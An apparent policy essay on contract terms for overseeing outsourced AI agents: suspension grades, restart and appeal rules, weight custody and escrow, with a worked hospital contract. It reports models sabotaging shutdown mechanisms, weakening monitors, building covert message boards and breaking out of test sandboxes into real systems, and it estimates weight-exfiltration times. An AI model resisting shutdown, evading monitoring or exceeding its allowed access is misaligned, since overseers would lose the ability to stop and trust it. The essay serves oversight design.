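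Suspension also can't prevent the first harmful action. It works against faults that do a little damage each time they recur, such as wrongly closing complaints. If a single action could be disastrous, such as deleting a hospital's patient records, the contract has to require human approval before the agent takes it.

### Four grades of suspension

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program reads the text and carries out the action, using credentials such as passwords and digital keys. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that conventional measures will stop this program whatever the model writes. It lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms usually control these places, and halting the agent at any one of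 them leaves something running elsewhere.

| Grade | What changes | Who can carry it out | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | The agent loses a tool, or its spending limit falls | The operator, or the appointing body for systems it owns | All its other work |
| Human sign-off | The agent drafts and a person approves | The operator, or the appointing body if requests pass through its systems | Errors that the person misses |
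| Revoked credentials | The agent's passwords and keys stop working | Whoever issued them | The model's output, and orders already sent to other firms |
| Full shutdown | The program and the model both stop | The operator or its host for the program; the model's host for the model | Copies running elsewhere |

An appointing body can do much of the suspension itself. A hospital that owns its calendar and patient records can cancel the agent's account on both. The operator could restart its program on another server, but it still couldn't reach the records. Stopping the model itself is harder, since on a service like Amazon's Bedrock only the host can do it. A developer that serves the model from its own machines can close the operator's account, but that might also stop the operator's agents at twenty other hospitals.

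Agents often hand tasks to other agents, so cancelling one agent's account may not stop the others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. A contract could require the operator to build its agents this way and give the overseer the power to revoke the original credential. Credentials could also expire every hour unless the overseer's system renews them. Perez discusses similar proposals for AI chips that stop working without regular authorisation.

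If a person has to approve each action, the agent's speed probably has to be limited too. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so an agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour would need 17 people checking without a break. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists both speed limits and human checkpoints.

Telling an agent to stop is unreliable. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Those tests were contrived, and in more realistic ones resistance to shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour. Agents can also obey the wrong person. One shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Agents have also sometimes weakened the monitoring meant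 to catch them. The agent should therefore have no control over the monitoring, the shutdown mechanism or the check on who is giving the order.

### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. The sponsor of a clinical trial, often a drug company, usually wants the trial to succeed. Patients and their doctors normally don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group while the trial is running, and advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop it.

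The committee and the sponsor agree on stopping rules before the results arrive. These rules have to allow for repeated checks. If a drug has no effect and a committee tests for a difference five times, at the usual 5% limit each time, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. A common rule, the O'Brien-Fleming rule, requires much stronger evidence at the start. At the first of five checks, the difference must be so large that chance would produce it about five times in a million. By the last check, the limit is about 4%. Committees often accept weaker evidence when the drug seems to be doing harm.

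A US government trial in the late 1980s shows why somebody needs to check outcomes early. Doctors were giving heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, and expected this to save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in 1989 the trial's monitoring committee found that 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The trial stopped using those two drugs and continued with a third. An overseer would see much the same pattern if an agent met its target for closed complaints while patients went without help, and could likewise suspend one function and keep the rest.

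Committees keep interim results private because early figures can mislead people who have a stake in them. In March 2015 the drug company Orexigen published results from the first quarter of a trial of its weight-loss drug, which appeared to cut heart attacks, strokes and related deaths by 41%. Once half the data was in, the apparent reduction was only 12% and could easily have been chance. The disclosure had compromised the trial, which ended early. An AI overseer should also keep some of its running test results from the operator, who could otherwise adjust the agent to pass those tests.

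A clinical trial's safety committee normally only advises the sponsor, which decides whether to stop the trial. Sponsors tend to follow advice to stop for safety. In December 2006 the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group, and Pfizer ended the trial the same day. A sponsor that ignored such a warning would have to explain any later deaths to regulators and courts. An AI operator may face much less pressure, so its contract should require it to obey a suspension.

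A committee that meets every few months would be far too slow to oversee an agent, but software can apply rules people have written in advance. US stock exchanges, for example, halt all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that fixing the level beforehand means nobody has to decide in a panic. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that automatic triggers cover only events somebody foresaw. The overseer therefore also needs the power to suspend an agent for reasons the rules don't cover.

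### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI could have stopped the agents weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service through which OpenAI supplied them with software. Other agents found notes like this and began to reply. By 26 May, some had found a way onto the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

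A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. The next day OpenAI found that someone had taken control of the service, and the company revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the problem did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

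The tests resumed on 7 July. Within a day, agents had built a new message board and regained internet access, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after another alert.

OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the work at any time. The revocation on 5 July was a real suspension, but it lasted two days and ended before the people in charge understood why the agents had behaved as they did. The June alert was ambiguous at the time because agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to attack things. Even so, a rule requiring any unexplained breach of an agreed boundary to be referred to an independent overseer would have given someone outside the team a chance to connect the warnings.

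The shutdown took ten days even though OpenAI was the developer, host and operator. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after the alert on 19 July, had shut down all known work using the main model's family by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its tests and is centralising its response to incidents. It restarts each kind of work separately, with monitoring and restricted network access. Its usual automatic reviewer, which was not running during the tests, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

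### Anthropic's models in another firm's test environment

In Anthropic's case, either of two firms could have stopped the work if it had known about the problem. Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks for testing AI models, ran exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the firms. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, in incidents dating back to April.

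Nobody noticed the incidents for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It found the three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected the break-ins. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the company on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached a real website through a test environment that should have been closed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta's models were also affected.

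In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, an unrelated public library of Python software. PyPI's security system limited the damage by automatically removing the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. In another incident, an unreleased Claude model worked out that its target was real and stopped by itself. But the older Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, so a contract can't rely on the agent to stop.

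The UK's AI Security Institute reacted faster in a similar case. It started a cybersecurity test on 25 July and detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. It stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute ran both the test and the monitoring, so it didn't have to persuade another firm to act. It took longer to inform OpenAI, one of the developers involved, which heard about the problem on 3 August.

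Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These include normally blocking internet access, checking the block before each test, and running a monitor that ends a run and alerts a person if the model leaves the agreed boundaries. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises to document each test's setup with its customers and recommends agreeing beforehand how to share records of an incident. OpenAI said it would review stop conditions and incident notices with its outside testers.

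These changes make a stop more likely, but the decision is still left to firms that want the tests finished. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so a one-day suspension could use up half the time. Irregular also controls what outsiders learn afterwards. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, security experts complained that Irregular's account left key questions unanswered, and the account did not give the total number of incidents. A contract could require the firm to report every incident to the overseer within 24 hours, and require the overseer to tell anyone affected.

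### When stopping does harm

Most alarms will be false if real incidents are rare. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that existing monitors flag most of the legitimate attacks in such tests as suspicious. Suppose a much better monitor catches 90% of real incidents and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless runs. If one run in 10,000 is a real incident, fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine. People who see that many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about faulty training environments as false positives.

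An overseer can tolerate more false alarms if each one costs little. If a suspension costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $H$ from a real fault, it is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of a real fault satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose a hospital's agent may be issuing wrong refunds, and a real fault would cost $50,000 by the end of the day. Blocking the agent from issuing refunds costs $500 in staff time, so the overseer should do it if the chance of a real fault is above 1%. Shutting down the whole service costs $20,000, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. Automatic triggers should therefore mostly use the mildest grade of suspension that stops the suspected harm.

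An abrupt stop can also leave work half done. An agent might have cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet booked the new one. Perez compares this with chemical plants, where a sudden stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a set order. An operator could write a shutdown sequence for its agent: accept no new tasks, finish or reverse the open ones, save the records, then revoke the credentials. If the agent is doing serious damage, the overseer should skip the sequence and revoke the credentials at once rather than cut the power, which may destroy the records that would explain the fault.

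Someone may also use the power to suspend an agent too broadly or for the wrong reason. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July. The government cited a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. The government never published its order, which made its reasons hard to test. An overseer could also misuse a suspension to win a dispute over fees, much as critics accused the Pentagon of punishing Anthropic in their dispute over limits on use.

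However, stopping AI systems too rarely may be the more common problem. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. With agents, what was missing was usually the technical ability to stop them. The reports are not a random sample of AI failures, but they support building and testing the off switch before the agent starts work.

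### Who may restart the agent

Whoever wants the agent running again should not decide whether it is safe. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a company security system in which users can clear some restrictions by passing a check, while only the security team can lift others, perhaps after interviewing the user and the user's manager. An AI contract could let the operator clear a minor automatic pause by passing a test that the overseer chose in advance. After a more serious suspension, only the overseer should be able to approve a restart.

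Before reinstating a suspended agent, the overseer should get a written explanation of the cause, see the repaired agent handle the cases that went wrong, and check whether earlier warnings had the same cause. The agent could then return in stages, beginning with human sign-off. If nobody can find the cause, the overseer might allow some low-risk work to resume but should not restore the permissions involved in the failure.

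The contract should also name a single body that decides when a suspended agent can restart. AstraZeneca paused its covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide on 6 September 2020 after a British participant developed an unexplained illness. The British trial resumed six days later, but the American one waited until 23 October because US regulators took longer to clear it. Regulators in different countries are entitled to disagree, but if a hospital's overseer, operator and host can each refuse a restart, the hospital could lose its service for weeks over a minor fault.

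An emergency stop needs a time limit, or it can become a dismissal without anyone having to justify it. Perez recommends that government stop orders state their reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows a fresh need, and set conditions for resuming. For a hospital's agent, the first stop could last 72 hours, and the overseer could extend it to 14 days by giving written reasons. The overseer would then have to approve a restart, end the contract or ask an arbitrator for more time. If the overseer misses a deadline, the agent should return only with human sign-off, since a missed deadline is not evidence that the agent is safe.

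The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, offers a model for appeals. A company would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider a stop order, and the government would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during the reconsideration, after which the company could go to a federal appeals court. The bill, which Congress hasn't passed, doesn't limit how long an order can last. A contract could set the same deadlines for appeals to an arbitrator whom both sides choose before the work starts. The agent should stay suspended during the appeal, because otherwise an operator could undo any suspension by appealing.

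An operator that loses its whole fee the moment its agent stops has a strong reason to hide problems. The appointing body could keep paying the operator's fixed costs during a suspension and recover the money if the operator's breach of contract caused the fault. The operator's staff should also be free to stop the agent without fear for their jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished.

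They also argue that a stop is unproven until someone has used or tested it. A hospital could test its own every three months, at a quiet hour with staff ready to take over, and measure the time from the overseer's order to the agent's last action. If the delay is 20 minutes, an agent working at 2,000 actions an hour can take more than 650 actions after the order. The hospital can decide whether that is acceptable before it gives the agent more permissions.

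## What the outgoing firm must hand back

A hospital that dismisses its operator has to recover whatever made the agent work and make sure the operator stops using it. The argument's last premise is that ending the contract achieves both, as it does in an investment fund, where a custodian holds the securities all along. Schools, nuclear laboratories and car lenders also use outside operators, and their contracts give the outgoing firm very different rights.

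### Schools that had to buy back their equipment

Charter schools are publicly funded but run by their own boards. In November 2005 the boards of ten charter schools in Cleveland hired subsidiaries of White Hat Management, a for-profit company, to operate the schools. Each board passed on 95 or 96% of the state money it received per pupil, along with its government education grants. White Hat used this money to provide buildings, pay staff and buy furniture, computers and books. It put some of the equipment in its own name.

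By the 2010–11 school year the state had closed two of the schools for academic failure and given five others poor ratings. The boards asked how White Hat had spent the money, and sued in May 2010 when it refused to tell them more. They also wanted the equipment, but their contracts let a departing school keep it only by paying White Hat the "remaining cost basis", which presumably means the purchase price minus depreciation. On that reading, a school that left two years after White Hat bought a $1,000 computer with a five-year life would owe $600 for a machine already bought with public money.

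In *Hope Academy Broadway Campus v. White Hat Mgt., L.L.C.* (2015), five of the seven justices of the Supreme Court of Ohio enforced the clause. The lead opinion doubted that the clause was wise, but noted that the boards had their own lawyers and had agreed to it. The boards had not argued that the contracts were unconscionable, so the court didn't consider the question. The boards could keep without further payment only property that White Hat had to buy in a school's name because of the funding source, as with some grants. One dissenter called the arrangement a conversion of public funds into private profit.

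Four justices also held that White Hat owed the schools a fiduciary duty, even though the contracts described it as an independent contractor. But the lead opinion found too little in the record to decide whether White Hat had breached that duty, and the court sent the case back for an inventory of the property. By then more than five years had passed since the boards sued, and Justice Paul Pfeifer assumed that much of the equipment was obsolete, lost or untraceable.

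The clause excluded White Hat's "proprietary materials", which the schools could not buy. A fine-tuner could use the same exclusion to keep the retrained weights, the instructions and the grading rules, which are most of what a hospital would want. An AI contract should name each item that belongs to the hospital, and the firm should update an inventory with every release. The contract should also require the firm to hand everything over before any dispute about payment is settled.

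### Changing the contractor at Los Alamos

The US government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and hires a contractor to run it. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022), a report from Congress's audit office, describes two changes of contractor, both after safety failures. The University of California ran the laboratory from 1943 until 2006, when it lost sole control after problems that included mishandled classified information and a laser accident that partly blinded a student.

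The consortium Los Alamos National Security then took over. Violations of nuclear safety rules stopped work at the plutonium facility from 2013 to 2017. Laboratory workers also packed a waste container with the wrong absorbent, and the container exploded in an underground store, which closed for about three years. The government let the consortium's contract expire in 2018, eight years before its latest possible end date, and a new consortium, Triad National Security, replaced it on 1 November.

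Most of the Los Alamos laboratory stayed where it was when Triad took over. The government already owned the site. Triad had to offer jobs to the existing staff, and *Triad Still on Track to Take Over Los Alamos on Nov. 1* (Leone, 2018) reports that the company sent out 10,200 offers. A few managers went back to the old consortium's parent companies. Triad had a four-month transition period before it became responsible for the laboratory.

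The *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, Triad's contract with the NNSA (the agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile), sets out what Triad must in turn hand over when it leaves. Triad must send the government's records to its successor or wherever else the agency directs. If the agency asks, it must also supply originals or copies of records that Triad itself owns, such as personnel files. It must transfer its title to the patents, licences and other intellectual property that arose at the laboratory as one package. A hospital could copy this arrangement by opening the cloud account itself and having the fine-tuner work inside it.

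A new operator that keeps nearly everything from its predecessor also keeps some of the problems. In 2022 GAO reported that safety had improved under Triad, but that injuries and a flood in a nuclear facility suggested the laboratory had not fully learned from earlier errors. The University of California belongs to Triad and had belonged to the consortium that Triad replaced. A new AI operator that inherits its predecessor's instructions and training data will also inherit any mistakes in them, so the overseer should review both before the new operator uses them.

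The changeover was also slow. The NNSA kept the failing consortium for an extra year to give itself time to award a new contract. It has since extended Triad's contract to October 2028 (GovConWire, 2022).

### Backup servicers

Lenders often bundle car loans and sell bonds that are repaid from the borrowers' payments. A firm called a servicer, usually connected to the lender, collects the payments. A trustee acts for the bondholders and can replace a servicer that fails, and some deals name a backup in advance. *Backup Servicing* (Gaon, 2025) compares three levels of readiness. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for an AI agent.

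| Backup | What it does beforehand | Time to take over | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Receives loan data monthly and confirms some of the figures | Several weeks | Stores the weights, instructions and data |
| Warm | Also analyses the loans regularly and keeps enough capacity to service them | About 30 days | Has the approved release installed and tested |
| Hot | Duplicates the servicer's work and checks it daily, without contacting borrowers | Immediate | Runs every live case in parallel, without acting on it |

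Firms define labels such as "cold" and "warm" backup differently, so a contract should state the number of days instead. Computershare's *You're in safe hands* offers cold backup in 90 days or more and warm backup in 60. Gaon found that hot backup was uncommon, probably because of its cost, and that many deals were unclear about which kind they had.

The bankruptcy of Tricolor, a US company that lent to car buyers with poor credit, tested one of these arrangements in September 2025. Tricolor filed on 10 September amid allegations of fraud. A firm called Vervent was the backup for most of its loans, for a fee of $3,000 a month in one of the deals. When Vervent's team was in Dallas on 16 September, Tricolor had already dismissed its employees and its loan-collection system was down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor’s New Loan-Service Team Is Locked Out of the Building* (2025). Vervent's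 *Beyond successor servicing* says that the Department of Justice had barred access to the offices and that nobody handed anything over.

A court authorised Vervent to take over on 19 September, and Vervent reported that it had loaded the borrowers' data by 1 October, three weeks after the bankruptcy. That is a reasonable time for a cold backup, but borrowers could not reach anyone about their loans in the meantime. An operator that collapses or leaves on bad terms may give a hospital no more help than Tricolor gave Vervent. The hospital should receive copies of the agent's records while the operator is still cooperating. Nightly copies would limit the loss to at most a day of patients' messages, compared with up to 30 days for monthly copies.

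A standby operator also has to be paid enough to take the job. When the lender Conseco Finance got into trouble in 2002, its deals ranked the servicing fee behind payments to investors. That was tolerable for a lender servicing its own loans, but an outside firm had little reason to accept it. A standby operator's contract should set its full fee in advance, and the fee should reflect the work of taking over in a crisis.

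### What remains after a fine-tuning contract

A fine-tuner may produce a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of changes that the computer combines with the base weights when the model runs. In the most common kind of adapter, the change to each large matrix $W$ of base weights is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. An adapter's small size makes it easy to move, but it works properly only with the base model the firm trained it on.

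The adapter or new weights are only part of what a successor needs.

| What remains | Who usually owns it | Can it move? | Can anyone check that the firm deleted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The developer | Yes, if the developer publishes them; otherwise only to a host it licenses | Rarely, and it matters little if they are public |
| Changed weights or adapter | Whoever the contract names | Yes with a public base model; usually not with a closed one | No, once the firm has held the file |
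| Training data and grading rules | The hospital for its own records; often the firm for the rest | Yes | No |
| Test sets | Whoever wrote them | Yes | No, so the overseer should write new ones |
| Standing instructions (prompts) | Often the firm, unless the contract gives them to the hospital | Yes, though they may suit only one model | No |
| Logs | Usually the hospital, within privacy law | Yes, if it exports them in time | Only on systems it controls |
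| Agent memory (notes saved between sessions) | Usually the hospital | Partly, since the format may fit only one host's software | Only on systems it controls |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them | The issuer makes new ones | No need, because it can cancel them |
| Staff know-how | Nobody, though some of it may be the firm's trade secret | Only with the people, or through training and documents | No |

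The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights. The hospital's rights to a fine-tuned model therefore depend mostly on its contract with the fine-tuner and on the licence for the base model. If that licence forbids a transfer, the fine-tuner can't give the hospital a right to the combined model, even if it promised to in the contract.

Consultancies often forbid clients to hire their staff. Los Alamos does nearly the opposite, which makes sense for AI work too, because the outgoing firm's engineers know which training examples caused trouble and why somebody added an odd line to the instructions. A contract could let the hospital or the next operator hire named engineers, though the engineers could still turn down the job. It could also require the outgoing firm to provide a fixed number of paid hours for the handover.

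### Copies that stay behind

A fine-tuner can return a model file and keep a copy, unlike a fund adviser, which no longer has shares once it transfers them. The fine-tuner could sell the hospital's model to a competitor or run a version that the overseer rejected as unsafe. Patients' details may also remain in the weights. An operator that never held the weights can still train another model on the agent's answers, a technique called distillation. If the agent has handled 100,000 complaints, the operator may have that many worked examples in its logs.

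Researchers have developed ways to test whether one model descends from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) divides them into watermarks and fingerprints. The owner adds a watermark by altering the model beforehand, whereas a fingerprint relies on features the model already has. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) notes that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks.

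That paper uses the order of the training data to test whether one model was derived from another. A model tends to remember best the examples it saw last. If the trainer shuffled the examples at random and recorded the order, an investigator can check whether a suspect model also remembers the later ones better. A model with a separate history would show this pattern only by chance, so a strong match is unlikely. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of public models. For all but six, the probability of such a strong match arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

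Other tests need only ordinary text answers from the suspect model. *Stemma* (2026) uses the original model's next-word probabilities to build a set of questions, then compares how the suspect model responds. The method assumes that the suspect model's provider does not detect these questions or change the answers. That is reasonable for a company that has merely forgotten where its model came from, but a firm hiding a forbidden copy would have strong reason to interfere.

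These tests also check for something slightly different from what the hospital needs to know, which is whether a product descends from its own fine-tuned version. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by training or compressing the original. By that definition, every product that the fine-tuner builds on the same public base model is derived from that base, and most of those products are legitimate. A test for the hospital would have to use features that came from the hospital's training, and the investigator should try it first on unrelated models with the same base. A different model distilled from the agent's answers may not count as derived under the paper's definition.

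The hospital could make such features itself before it hands over its data. Suppose it invents 20 internal forms, assigns each at random to one of four departments, and includes the forms and their departments in the training examples. A model that never saw the examples should get about five departments right by chance. It would get 12 or more right less than once in 1,000 attempts, so a score that high from a suspect model would call for an explanation. But the fine-tuner might notice the invented forms and remove them, later training might erase them, and a model distilled from the agent's answers would probably never see them. The hospital would also have to choose forms that no patient would ask about.

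All of these tests require access to the suspected copy. If the firm uses it only inside its own offices, the overseer may never learn that the copy exists.

### When the developer controls the base model

With a closed model, the weights often never leave the host, so neither the fine-tuner nor the hospital can take a copy, and the hospital can use the model only as long as the host agrees to run it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, after giving notice on 14 October 2026. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave these customers three. A customer that needs 120 days to retrain and test a replacement would be four weeks short.

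They may also have no model to retrain. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A hospital with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would lose OpenAI's standard tool for repeating the training eight days before it lost the model. OpenAI suggests that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

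Test sets and instructions can disappear in the same way. OpenAI scheduled the closure of its stored prompts and evaluation tools for 30 November 2026, with nearly six months' notice and recommended replacements. A careful customer could move in time, but a hospital whose operator had set up the account might not have known it needed to move.

Another host sometimes keeps an old model available. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, says that Microsoft will keep running fine-tuned models after retirement and let its current customers continue training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A hospital that had fine-tuned GPT-4o only through OpenAI would probably have to repeat the training on Microsoft's service, if Microsoft accepted it as a customer.

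A public base model removes the developer's control, because nobody can withdraw a file that the hospital has downloaded. But a public model may be less capable than a closed one, and it makes the copying problem worse, since the fine-tuner can use a copy of the returned file anywhere. With either kind of model, the hospital should own the training data and grading rules and store them itself, so that it can at least hire someone to try the training again on another model.

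### Custody and keys

The hospital can prevent most copying by never giving the firm the weights. A custodian, such as a cloud host with no other business with the fine-tuner, would store them and supply the computers. The fine-tuner would send training jobs and receive test results, and the operator would send requests and receive answers. When the contract ended, the custodian would close the firm's account and open one for its successor. The sixth premise therefore holds fairly well if a custodian keeps the weights from the start, but it fails if the firm trained the model on its own machines.

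A custodian can also limit how much data leaves. A model with 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes. An agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour, each producing two kilobytes of text, normally outputs 4 megabytes an hour. If the custodian capped output at that rate, the agent would need nearly two years to smuggle out the weights, even if it did no other work. It could smuggle out an adapter less than 1% of that size within a week, so the custodian should store adapters as carefully as whole models.

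Custody doesn't prevent distillation, because the operator needs to see the agent's answers to do its job. The hospital could keep the full logs in its own account and forbid the operator to train on them, but the operator can usually save any answer it can read. The custodian could also make a copy for itself. The custodian needs the developer's permission to hold a closed model, which in practice limits the choice to hosts that already sell that model.

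Encryption can reduce the need to trust one custodian. The hospital stores the weights in encrypted form and splits the key so that no single party can use it. Suppose the key is the number 7. The hospital picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x$$

It gives the overseer $f(1) = 10$, keeps $f(2) = 13$ for itself, and gives the custodian $f(3) = 16$. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key, 7, at $x = 0$. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, and real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. After a dismissal, the parties can refuse to unlock the model for the old operator, and if one share is lost, the holders of the other two can still recover the key.

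If everyone who holds a share of the decryption key destroys their share, every encrypted copy of the weights becomes useless, including forgotten backups. The hospital can then disable those copies without finding them all, much as it can cancel credentials. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the machine then may be able to save the weights or the key, unless attested hardware prevents this.

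### Escrow and standby operators

Under an escrow agreement, a neutral third party stores a copy of what the hospital would need and releases it after a stated event, such as the outside firm's dismissal or bankruptcy. Escrow suits cases where the outside firm insists on fine-tuning the model on its own machines. It protects the hospital from being left with nothing, but the outside firm keeps its original, so escrow does not stop it from using the model.

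The deposit may also be useless because it is six months old, lacks the chat template, or contains weights that need software only the fine-tuner has. After each approved release, the overseer should have someone else rebuild the agent from the deposit on a clean machine and compare its answers with those of the running service. Notice of termination should be enough to open the escrow, without proof of a breach.

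A standby operator would already have done this rebuilding, and its staff would know how to run the agent. Having a standby helps the hospital continue but doesn't make the old firm stop. It also adds another company that might hold the weights, patient records and passwords. A cold standby could avoid some of this risk by storing only encrypted files until it is needed. A hot standby has to see every live case, and the hospital may decide the extra exposure isn't worth a faster changeover.

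### Deletion certificates

A deletion certificate is a signed statement that the firm has destroyed its copies. A useful one lists the fingerprint of each file, the systems that held it, any subcontractors that received it, and the dates when old backups will expire. An executive who has to sign such a list may ask staff to search properly, which can turn up forgotten copies, but the certificate can't prove that no other copy exists.

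Even regulators rely on a company's own statement that it has deleted a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models that it had developed with users' photos, and to confirm the deletion in a statement under penalty of perjury. An overseer cannot make a comparable threat of prosecution, so it needs to threaten a financial penalty for a false statement.

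If a secret copy is worth $V$ to the firm and the chance of discovery is $q$, a penalty $P$ will deter a firm that cares only about money if

$$P > \frac{V}{q}.$$

If a copy is worth $500,000 to the firm and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to deter the firm from keeping one. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce a penalty far above any plausible loss, and a small consultancy may be unable to pay it. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would cut the necessary penalty to $1 million. The hospital could do this by auditing the firm's storage and paying former employees who report a copy, though the audit would have to protect the firm's other customers. It could also hold back part of the final fee for a year, so that it would not have to sue for at least that part.

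## A worked contract for a fine-tuned agent

Suppose a hospital group receives 1,000 referral letters a day from family doctors asking a specialist to see a patient. It hires an outside firm, the operator, to fine-tune a closed frontier model on past letters and run it as an agent. The agent books about 900 appointments a day on its own and passes the other letters to staff, including nearly all of the 20 or so urgent ones. The contract below and all the hospital's figures are illustrative.

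The agent only flags letters that might be urgent, and a nurse decides. Developers' terms support this division of work. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, the company's products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and customers must provide oversight suited to what an agent does for them.

### The terms

A committee of five holds the oversight rights and is a party to the contract. Three members are independent of both the operator and the hospitals' managers. The other two are the medical director and the head of operations, who know how booking works and want the agent running. One named member is on duty each week to receive alarms because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, responsibility can become unclear in a committee unless each decision has an identifiable owner.

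| Subject | Term | Reason for the number | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | The group's governing board appoints the independent members for three years, one each year, and sets aside their pay 12 months ahead | Replacing two of the three takes at least two rounds of appointments; a year's pay should outlast most disputes | Company boards, Meta's Oversight Board |
| Approval | A new release needs three votes, two of them independent. The committee has 10 days for tests, 14 for a trial run on live letters without acting on them, and 5 to decide | Ten days allow one round of repairs; 14 bring about 280 urgent letters; 5 allow a second meeting | Votes from US funds; trial run new |
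| Urgent letters | A release fails if it flags urgent letters less often than the current one by more than 1 percentage point | With 1,000 test letters, chance alone would cause this about 3% of the time | New |
| Evidence | The operator delivers training data and grading rules with each release, and copies of its logs every night | A sudden exit would lose at most a day's records | New |
| Incidents | The operator reports within 24 hours | Nurses can reread a day's letters in about 17 hours of work | Public procurement, with a shorter deadline |
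| Mild suspension | Any member can remove permissions or require human sign-off for 72 hours | It covers a weekend | New |
| Full suspension | Any two members can revoke the agent's credentials or shut it down for 14 days. Hospital staff act within 15 minutes | A repair needs a 14-day trial run; the agent handles about 10 letters in 15 minutes | Clinical trials; the speed is new |
| Termination | Two independent members can dismiss the operator on 0 to 60 days' notice, without a fee. The contract lapses after a year unless the committee renews it | Sixty days is the limit in fund law; a ready standby makes zero possible | US funds, with a stronger independent vote |
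| Change of owner | The operator reports a deal within 24 hours of signing. The contract ends when the deal closes, unless the committee approves by the same vote as for a release | Early notice leaves time to prepare a replacement | US funds |
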